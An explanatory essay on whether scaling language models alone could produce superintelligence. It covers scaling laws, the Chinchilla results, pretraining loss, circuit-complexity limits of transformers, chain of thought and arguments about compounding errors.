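# Is a bigger model enough for superintelligence, or does the way it is trained set the limit?

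## What the question means

Large language models are programs that predict text. After further training, they can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Since 2020, developers have improved them both by making them larger and by changing how they train them. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work. Some people expect larger models to reach it with few other changes. Others think the training limits what models can do, and that a bigger model trained the same way would fail at much the same tasks. Much of the disagreement depends on what "bigger" means.

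### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The model's size, N, is the number of parameters. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives N for a standard transformer as roughly 12 × the number of layers × the square of the layers' width. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, and so about 175 billion parameters.

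The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage, it processes a very large body of text and code. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. D is the number of tokens the model processes over the whole run.

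Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, C ≈ 6 × N × D. The six arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out the adjustments afterwards takes about four more operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, calculates the model's training compute as 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A model a tenth of that size would need the same compute if it were trained on ten times as much text, so you can't work out a model's size from its training compute alone.

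Developers track pretraining by its loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the true next token of text it has not seen. A lower loss is better. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 2% after "I", "like" 20% after "I really", and "chocolate" 1% after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms are 3.91, 1.61 and 4.61, and their average, 3.38, is the loss. If the model had given "chocolate" 10%, the loss would have been 2.61. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. For a loss of 3.38, perplexity is about 29, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely tokens. The loss can never reach zero because no one's writing is wholly predictable, and nobody knows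 how low it could go.

This stage produces a base model, which continues documents fluently but has not been rewarded for doing what a user asks. Developers therefore then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. Mathematics and programming suit RL because a computer can often check the answer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that RL teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and the pretraining loss does not depend on RL.

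Much of the gain from RL comes through chain of thought, reasoning that the model writes out step by step before it answers. It began as a prompting technique. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how adding a few worked examples with intermediate steps, or just the words "Let's think step by step", got better answers from existing models. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, recalls in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 could use such reasoning productively, and that OpenAI then deliberately trained for it. This training produced the "reasoning models" of recent years.

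The training regime is everything about training other than size: the data, the objective, the optimisation recipe and the stages after pretraining. Researchers disagree about what the later stages do. Pachocki writes of *eliciting* capabilities already latent in the base model, and Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge and later training gives access to it. Kaplan instead uses the word *teach*. If RL only draws out what pretraining put there, the base model sets the limit, but if RL builds abilities that the base model lacked, the limit depends on the training regime.

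### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that scaling will lead to superintelligence may be making any of three claims. The size claim is that more parameters would be enough, with everything else unchanged. The compute claim is that more compute would be enough if parameters and training tokens grew together while the kind of data, the objective and the later training stages stayed the same. The regime claim is only that *some* way of training, perhaps one that nobody has tried, would lead to superintelligence given enough compute. Anyone who accepts the size claim should accept the other two, but an argument that refutes the size claim may not refute either of the others.

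A formula from Kaplan and colleagues shows how the size claim can fail while the compute claim holds. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and fitted the loss to

L(N, D) = [(8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10¹³ / D]^0.095

Formulas like this one, which predict loss or performance from size, data or compute, are called scaling laws. The following losses come from applying the formula well beyond the range of the experiments, purely as an illustration.

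| Parameters | 23 billion tokens | 230 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.43 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion | 2.19 | 2.02 |
| 100 billion | 2.11 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 billion | 2.09 | 1.70 |

With 23 billion tokens, increasing the parameters a thousandfold lowers the loss to 2.09. An even larger model would do no better, because the data term in the bracket does not shrink. If some ability appears only at a loss of 1.8, no model trained on that dataset would reach it, whatever its size, but a model with 100 billion parameters and ten times the text would. The Chinchilla experiments of 2022 found that data matters more relative to model size than these figures imply, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution, but the argument does not depend on them.

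The compute claim can also fail while the regime claim holds. Suppose one developer uses ever more compute for next-token prediction only, and the model never becomes good at finding its own mistakes because published text mostly shows finished work. A second developer uses part of the same compute for RL on problems whose answers a program can check, and the model gets better at finding its mistakes. The example is invented but plausible. Pachocki concedes that chain of thought brings "a drastic increase in capabilities" without changing perplexity.

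The claim that training sets the limit also has opponents, at least for today's networks. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* divides the sceptics into those who blame how developers train language models and those who blame the models' structure. The second group thinks no training would be enough without a new architecture.

### What it means for an input to bind

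The input that "sets the limit" is the binding constraint, the one whose increase would now raise capability most if the others were held fixed. The table gives an example, using loss as a proxy for capability. At 1 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens, ten times the parameters would lower the loss by 0.24 and ten times the tokens by only 0.05, so size is the binding constraint. At 100 billion parameters and the same 23 billion tokens, ten times the parameters would lower the loss by about 0.02 and ten times the tokens by 0.32. Increasing only the model's size has made data the binding constraint. A developer with a budget would compare gains per dollar instead of gains per tenfold increase, and might get a different answer.

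The same figures show that model size and data are complements, meaning that more of one raises the return on the other. Going from 100 billion to 1,000 billion parameters gains about 0.02 with the smaller dataset and 0.09 with the larger. Kaplan and colleagues give the rule of thumb that performance improves predictably as long as parameters and data grow together, but returns diminish if one is held fixed while the other grows.

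Something similar may be true of pretraining and the stages that follow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, TheZvi reads OpenAI's published losses as showing little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If so, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models, and pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. This is only indirect evidence of which input limited progress, because where a company finds gains also depends on where it chooses to look. But if better base models make RL more productive, whether size or training sets the limit can be answered only for a given date and starting point.

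### No agreed test for superintelligence

This section defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work. That definition is common, but others draw the line elsewhere. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the level of large groups of top human experts combined, and reserves "superintelligence" for whatever goes beyond that. The meaning of AGI is also disputed. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) observe that people who talk about AGI often disagree on what it is, and they doubt that humans are general in the required sense. The engineer Arseny Moskvichev complains in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that there is no roadmap to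 such a poorly defined goal and no reliable way to recognise it.

In December 2026, the strongest models help settle mathematical problems that had been open for generations. They also do some of their developers' research, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the evaluator METR estimates Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of the models' research work. The models are not yet superintelligent. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that on the messy work inside those companies models manage far shorter tasks than benchmark trends project.

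All evidence on the question is therefore extrapolated from lesser capabilities. Nobody can train two superintelligences, one by size and one by method, and compare them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that forecasters also cannot project benchmark scores for the AIs of 2035 when nobody has built a benchmark that would challenge them. Even a crude mathematics test can rank two models correctly, but that doesn't show how many more steps of the same size separate the better one from superintelligence. Counting those steps would require each point on the scale to stand for the same amount of ability all the way up, and no benchmark guarantees that.

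### Where the argument started

The debate usually starts from a short essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have always ended up beating methods built on researchers' own knowledge. Its examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The essay makes claims about computation, not parameter counts, though people often cite it in favour of bigger models. It names two ways to use computation, search and learning. The program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search and little learning. Sutton's lesson is closest to the regime claim, and it adds advice about which regimes to look for. Sutton also wants agents that can discover as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered, which fits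 poorly with pretraining on human text.

A year later, GPT-3 provided the best early evidence for the size claim. Brown and colleagues trained eight models on the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens, while increasing size 1,400-fold, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Performance rose fairly smoothly with size on most tasks. The larger models were also better at picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. On a trivia test, the largest model scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several. But it did little better than chance on some tasks, such as judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

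In the same paper, Brown and colleagues concluded that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits". They noted that GPT-3's training objective weights every token equally, whether or not it matters. They added that useful systems might need to take actions towards goals, whereas GPT-3 only makes predictions, and that text alone leaves out much of the physical world. Their proposed remedies included RL and training on images. The team behind the most famous scaling result of its day thus rejected the compute claim, and with it the size claim.

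In 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern set out a "strong" version of the scaling hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. It holds that once researchers have a scalable architecture, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. The "weak" version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, holds that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece can then scale. The strong version sounds like the claim that a bigger model is enough, but Gwern's reasoning requires data and compute to grow as well. Gwern argues that neural networks are "lazy". Memorising a few sums is easier than learning the rules of addition, so a network will memorise them until it meets more sums than it can store that way. Gwern's sketch of a future system was a model 100 times larger, trained on 100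 times the data, at the core of an RL agent that practises thousands of tasks.

An argument about loss lies behind this. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character of text. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers that to about 5, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Humans score roughly 0.7. As a model nears that level, the remaining improvements are mostly hard ones. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing, would lower the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, and consistent plots or sound causal reasoning would lower it by even less. On Gwern's account, a model that predicted text as well as a person would therefore have to understand what a person understands.

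Before GPT-3, Gwern found this argument hard to refute and equally hard to believe. Success might require more text than exists, impossibly large models, or a different architecture. Models might also keep learning surface facts without ever learning anything deeper. GPT-3 convinced Gwern, and a follow-up two years later reported that the curves had not bent. But Gwern has never claimed to know which abilities would appear at which loss. In 2026 Pachocki, who had access to OpenAI's internal figures, wrote that this had not been clear in advance to anyone there either.

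## Theory: what a larger next-token predictor could and could not learn

Gwern's argument ends with a model that predicts text as well as a person does. One objection to expecting more than this is that people wrote the text, so a model that learns from it should become at most as capable as the best of them. If so, neither more parameters nor more compute could turn a text predictor into a superintelligence. The reply concerns the prediction task itself, regardless of which network performs it.

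### Is there a human ceiling?

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known example in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues, the detective names the culprit on the last page. A model would have to follow the clues to predict that name reliably.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Anyone with a computer can write such a list by picking the primes first and multiplying them. To predict the list from left to right, a model would have to factor each product. If the product has 300 digits and the first factor has 150, a model that can't factor can do little better than give every digit a probability of 10%. Its loss would be 2.3 per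 digit, or about 345 for the whole factor, compared with zero for a model that could factor.

The argument from such cases to superhuman ability has five premises:

1. The loss falls whenever the model gives the true next token a higher probability, however the author arrived at that token.
2. Some text is harder to predict than it was to write.
3. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore have to capture what produced the text, which sometimes takes more than human ability.
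4. A large enough model, trained on text, gets close to the lowest possible loss.
5. People can put the resulting ability to use, for example by asking the model questions.

The premise about the loss is true by definition. The average loss equals H + G, where H is the unpredictability that remains for any predictor that sees only the preceding words, and G measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. G is zero only when the two match, regardless of what the writer of the text knew. Scoring one token at a time also doesn't make a model short-sighted. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses the example of chess, where a model can predict a player's next move more easily if it works out what could happen later in the game. Attention passes information between tokens in a transformer, so training also adjusts the computation at each position to help with later positions.

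Some text is also harder to predict than to write. Yudkowsky points out that people work for hours on text that a model must predict in one pass per token, and that the results section of a scientific paper reports outcomes the researchers may not have foreseen. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes doctors who write case histories of a new disease that none of them understands. The doctors only have to record what happens, but a model would predict their records better if it learned how the disease behaves.

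A perfect predictor would therefore have to capture much of what lies behind the text. Yudkowsky credits Sutskever with describing text as the shadow of the processes that cause it. But text leaves out some information about those processes. When a news story is about to give the result of a coin toss, the best possible predictor gives heads 50%, and greater intelligence wouldn't improve on that. A model may also find an easier way to predict the right token. It could name the murderer in a crime novel without following any clues, because crime writers tend to favour the helpful friend with no apparent motive.

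### The predictor that training finds

The argument's weak premise is that a large enough model gets close to the lowest possible loss. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that we can't infer what loss a particular system will reach from the minimum of its loss function. Another replied that Yudkowsky claims only that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. The argument holds under that reading, but it doesn't establish how far a model will improve. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT obviously won't predict a number's prime factors when the primes are large.

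One obstacle is the amount of training text. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the test loss of a model trained on a fixed dataset levels off as the model grows. Extra parameters bring the model closer to the best predictor it can learn from that dataset, which may be far worse than the best possible predictor of text in general.

A model may also fail to learn a skill because few tokens depend on it. Suppose that one token in a billion is a digit of a large prime factor. Learning to factor would lower the model's average loss by only about two billionths, so training would encourage it very weakly. Reasoning skills that help predict many kinds of text are more likely to be learned, because they improve predictions across billions of tokens.

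Some tasks also can't be learned gradually. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the parameters, makes many small changes, each of which should lower the loss slightly. Yudkowsky mentions pages that print a hash followed by the text it was computed from. A hash is easy to compute from a text but extremely hard to reverse. A network that had half of a method for reversing a good hash would probably predict the text no better than one that had none of it, so training would have no partial progress to build on.

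The premise that the model's ability can be put to use also has a gap. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character and predicts the character's errors without being prone to them herself. This is little help to someone who wants correct answers, because the most likely continuation of a mediocre essay is more mediocre writing. Sutskever's answer, in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, was to ask the model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. That might work, but the model would have to extrapolate. Its training data contains no text by someone wiser than everyone who has ever written, so pretraining never corrects its guesses about what such a person would write. Even if a very large model had superhuman abilities, it might need later training to use them in its answers.

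### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Other theoretical limits apply even if training finds the best possible parameters. A transformer's layers run one after another, so the number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says today's frontier models probably have around 100 layers.

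Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates, each of which switches on when at least a set number of its inputs are on. As the input length n grows, the number of gates may grow up to some fixed power of n, such as n³, but the number of layers of gates must stay the same. Multiplying and sorting numbers are both in TC⁰. Such circuits can simulate a transformer because each of its layers consists mostly of sums and simple functions, which a few layers of gates can compute. The proof assumes that the length of the numbers inside the model is proportional to the logarithm of n. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precise numbers than anyone uses in practice.

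Following a shuffle seems to lie outside this class. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 3. The ball moves to position 2, then to 5, stays there during the third swap and ends at 3. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so if a layer handled one swap, n swaps would take n layers.

A network can take a shortcut by merging the first two swaps into a single rearrangement while it merges the next two, and so on down the list. It then merges the results in pairs until one rearrangement remains. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, and a list of a million takes twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but for a long enough list it exceeds any fixed number of layers.

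A wider network could try to use fewer rounds by merging more rearrangements at once. Five cups have 120 arrangements, so a table of every way to merge two rearrangements has 14,400 entries. A table for merging three has 1.7 million, and one for merging ten has about 6 × 10²⁰. Complexity theorists believe that no other method avoids such rapid growth while keeping the number of layers fixed. They write this belief as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, where NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of n.

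Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their limit concerns exact solutions for large enough inputs. If each round of merging took two layers, a 100-layer model could in principle follow 2⁵⁰ swaps of the cups, about a million billion, which is far more than any prompt contains. So a real model that loses track of the ball after a few dozen swaps has failed to learn a method that would fit in its layers.

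The limit matters more for problems without a known shortcut. One example is Horn-clause satisfiability, which involves deciding whether a conclusion follows from some starting facts and a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C" and "if C and D, then E". The rules can form a chain as long as the list, with each rule's conclusion serving as a condition of the next, and nobody knows how to work through all such chains in a logarithmic number of rounds. For a list of a few thousand rules, 100 layers might be too few.

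### What writing the steps out adds

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 proof does not cover models that read their own output. Their follow-up, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), shows that a transformer that can write t intermediate tokens before it answers can do anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in t steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work on an input of n tokens in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

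In the shuffle, the model could write the ball's position after every swap and read it back before handling the next. Each token it writes also requires another pass through all the layers, so 1,000 tokens in a 100-layer model allow a chain of up to 100,000 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal find that the model gains little if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of n. The table gives how many tokens they prove are enough for several tasks. They assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the model rescales its numbers.

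| Task | Out of reach for an immediate answer if | Written steps that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Follow n swaps of five cups | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | proportional to n |
| Find whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets | TC⁰ ≠ NL | proportional to n² |
| Follow if-then rules to a conclusion | TC⁰ ≠ P | some fixed power of n |
| Find values that satisfy a list of logical conditions (SAT) | TC⁰ ≠ NP | more than any fixed power of n, unless P = NP |

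P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, meaning a number that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in a polynomial number of steps, and NL is the class it can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. Transformers that can write out a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems in P.

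These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. Much published text gives results without the working, so a model that has only learned to predict such text may not write out useful intermediate steps, even if it has enough layers to use them. The limit then depends less on the model's size than on whether its training, or a good prompt, gets it to write those steps.

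### Why width helps less than depth

N grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to the number of layers, so a developer could make GPT-3 a hundred times larger either by making its 96 layers ten times wider or by keeping the width and using 9,600 layers. Both models would have the same N, but only the deeper one could carry out a longer chain of dependent steps in a single pass than GPT-3 can. A model with a fixed number of layers stays inside TC⁰ as long as its width grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that letting the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length is enough both for shuffles of the kind above and for finding routes.

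Developers usually make larger models both wider and deeper. In the GPT-3 experiments, the largest model had about 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest but only eight times as many layers (96 against 12). On a task where each layer carries out one step and no shortcut exists, the largest model could therefore complete at most eight times as many sequential steps as the smallest.

A deeper model takes longer to run because its layers have to run in order, whereas a chip can compute the entries of a wide layer simultaneously. During training, a transformer processes all the tokens of a document in parallel, which is a large part of why developers can train it on so much text. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture this parallel will have similar limits. One alternative is to feed the last layer's numbers back into the first, without turning them into words, so that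 the model can run through its layers as often as a problem requires. *The Specter Of Neuralese* reports that such a system now exists. The TC⁰ theorem doesn't cover a model that can repeat this loop as often as it needs, although it would still apply to each pass.

### Unproved assumptions, and the results of 2026

All four rows of the table depend on unproven assumptions, some riskier than others. TC⁰ lies inside NC¹, which lies inside NL, then P, then NP. If TC⁰ equals NC¹, a model that answers immediately could in principle solve the cups task, while the rules task might remain out of reach. The permanent is a number calculated from a square matrix. In 1999 the complexity theorist Eric Allender proved, without relying on any such assumption, that computing it lies outside a strict version of TC⁰, in which one simple recipe must generate the circuits for every input length. Later work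 placed transformers with fixed parameters inside this version.

In January 2026, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* described the separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ as widely believed but unproved. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* noted that proving strong limits on TC⁰ circuits with more than a few layers was still a central open problem. AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory that autumn, so it is worth checking whether the separation has been settled too.

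P ≠ NP does not seem to have been proved. In October and November, OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard form of the SAT problem in the table. The algorithms refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any such algorithm must be, but Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that P versus NP remains open. On 23 November the two companies published independent proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which show that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* points out that P ≠ NP doesn't follow from them. A proof of P ≠ NP would establish the assumption about SAT, but not the ones about cups, routes or rules.

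The nearest result came from an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one step in the proof shows that any general circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs more gates than a fixed multiple of the list's length. In Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Williams says this kind of problem has been like a black hole for research since the early 1970s. But the result concerns the total number of gates, and checking for duplicates is well inside TC⁰, because a circuit can compare all the pairs at once and then test whether any pair matched.

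### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued in talks since 2023 that producing text token by token is itself the problem. His argument assumes that each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, that these errors are independent, and that later tokens can't correct them. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, this probability is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concluded that such models can't be fixed without a major redesign.

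The arithmetic in LeCun's formula is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent, and both assumptions are poor. Most tokens are easy, such as the rest of a word that has already begun, and a few decisions carry most of the risk, so the n in the exponent should be closer to the number of hard decisions. A model can also recover from an error. Suppose a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each token, and a model that has gone wrong notices and recovers with probability r. In the long run, it is on the right track a fraction r/(r + e) of the time. With e at 1% and r at 10%, that is 91%, however long the answer. LeCun's formula is the case where r is zero, and it would also rule out long proofs by a mathematician who never reread their work.

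The proofs of VP ≠ VNP also count against LeCun's strong conclusion. Anthropic's proof passed three independently built proof checkers, which reject a proof if any step is wrong. A system that searches for a proof can discard a failed attempt and start again, so r is far from zero. But these systems do not show that size was enough, because they relied on far more than pretraining.

The theory of imitation learning offers a better version of LeCun's worry. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that an imitator that errs with probability e per step on the expert's own path can make on the order of e × T² errors over T steps. Errors can compound this way because one mistake may lead to situations the expert never demonstrated, where the imitator has nothing to copy. With e at 0.01% and T at 1,000, that is up to 100 errors. A year later Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell showed that the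 total can fall to the order of e × T, or 0.1 errors in the same example, if the imitator acts for itself during training, the expert corrects it in the situations it reaches, and mistakes are recoverable.

A larger model may have a lower e, the chance of an error at each token, and halving e roughly doubles the length at which LeCun's formula reaches any given success rate. The ability to recover from errors depends less on size than on practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which a model gets in reinforcement learning but hardly at all in pretraining. A large base model could still learn to recover, since people do write corrections and second thoughts, but pretraining doesn't specifically train this skill.

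### Human data and experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton object to the data instead. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can give a model broad competence but can't by itself take it beyond human knowledge, because new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are not in the data. They want agents that act, observe what happens and learn from rewards from the environment. They add that if a human judge scores actions without seeing their consequences, the agent can't discover strategies that the judge undervalues. One of their examples is DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

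They give the example of an agent trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. An agent trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. To get beyond either explanation, the agent would have to make predictions, test them and revise its principles.

The claim that a model "can't exceed human data" partly conflicts with the argument about perfect prediction. Ancient astronomers recorded the positions of the planets night after night. To predict those tables well enough, a model would benefit from learning something like Kepler's laws, which none of the astronomers knew. So the claim is too strong if it means that a model can't exceed what the people who wrote its training data understood. But no ancient table could have revealed the structure of DNA, however large the model, because nobody had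 made an observation that depended on it. If the evidence for a discovery is already somewhere in the text, a larger model with more compute could in principle extract it; otherwise, someone or something has to run the experiment.

Individual errors can also cancel out. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data if it always chose its most probable move. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most popular move is often better than a typical player's choice. However, this method doesn't correct a mistake that all the players share.

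Mathematics is an odd case for Silver and Sutton's argument, because a theorem follows from its axioms without any new observation. A proof checker adds a reliable signal about which attempts worked, even when no human has solved the problem. A pure text predictor has no such signal during training. It could check its reasoning if it had learned how, but pretraining rewards it for predicting the common mistakes that appear in the text.

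### Possibilities without rates

Theory therefore rules out two simple answers. The prediction task isn't limited to human ability just because humans wrote the text, and a model that answers in one pass stays within the limits of TC⁰ however wide it is. But these arguments don't establish how much e falls when a model has ten times the parameters, how many of its layers it learns to use well, or how much text it needs before learning the disease improves its predictions more than learning the doctors' habits.

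We do not even know how far models are from the best possible predictor. A model with a loss of 0.8 on OpenAI's own evaluation text could improve its predictions only a little if the lowest possible loss were 0.7, but a great deal if it were 0.4. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as it nears the minimum, while each small reduction brings a larger leap in intelligence. The slowdown follows from the existence of a minimum, but the larger leaps are a conjecture that only measurements of trained models can test.

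## Pretraining experiments that vary size, data and recipe

Researchers can train many small models to measure what a larger model gains. They change the number of parameters, the amount of text or the training recipe, keep the rest the same, and compare the models' loss on text they have not seen. Developers of frontier models usually change all of these at once, so the small experiments are the closest thing to a direct test of the claim that a bigger model is enough.

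### How Chinchilla beat a model four times its size

Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their runs that as training compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. By early 2022 the largest dense model had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but was trained on slightly less text.

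Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. By that rule, DeepMind's own Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, was about four times too large for the compute used to train it. The team used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

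The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser, the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters, and its training program kept a more precise copy of those parameters. In a test on a model with 680 million parameters, these changes alone clearly lowered the loss. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test questions. A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence. Using 10²¹ operations for each, the team trained a model with 4.7 billion parameters, roughly the size that Kaplan's rule recommends, and one with 2.8 billion, which finished with the lower loss.

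The two teams disagreed partly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower it over the course of a run, and the loss drops as they do. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and relied on losses from partway through, when the learning rate was still high. The losses would have been lower if the schedule had ended at that point, so short runs looked worse than they were. At small budgets, a large model can be trained only briefly, so the error made the best size look too small. The error disappeared at large budgets, so the best size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does.

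Kaplan's models were also small, most under 100 million parameters, and the team didn't count embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Embeddings take up much of a small model. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), they make up 53% of the smallest model in the main experiment and 15% of the largest. Leaving them out makes small models seem smaller than they are, which again exaggerates how fast the best size grows with compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to this way of counting and the small scale of the runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the Chinchilla analysis and found its guidance robust. For about two years, developers trained models that were too large for the compute they used, partly because of an unsuitable learning-rate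 schedule and a choice about which parameters to count.

### An infinitely large model on the same text

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their runs that gives a literal answer to what size alone can do:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, which the previous section called H. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

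For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. If N goes to infinity while the text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the middle term vanishes. The most that size alone could do is lower the loss to 1.85 and perplexity from 6.9 to 6.4. The original 70-billion-parameter model would reach the same loss with about 13 times as much text, or 18 trillion tokens.

The comparison with data depends heavily on how the formula is fitted. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted it to 240 of the original data points, which they recovered from a figure in the DeepMind paper. They found that the program behind the original fit had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded its coefficients too coarsely. With the unrounded coefficients, the estimate of 13 times as much text rises to about 25 times. The new fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01,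 α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. It gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for an infinitely large model trained on the same text. Under this fit, no amount of extra text would improve the 70-billion-parameter model as much as making it infinitely large, because even infinite text would only lower its loss to 1.90.

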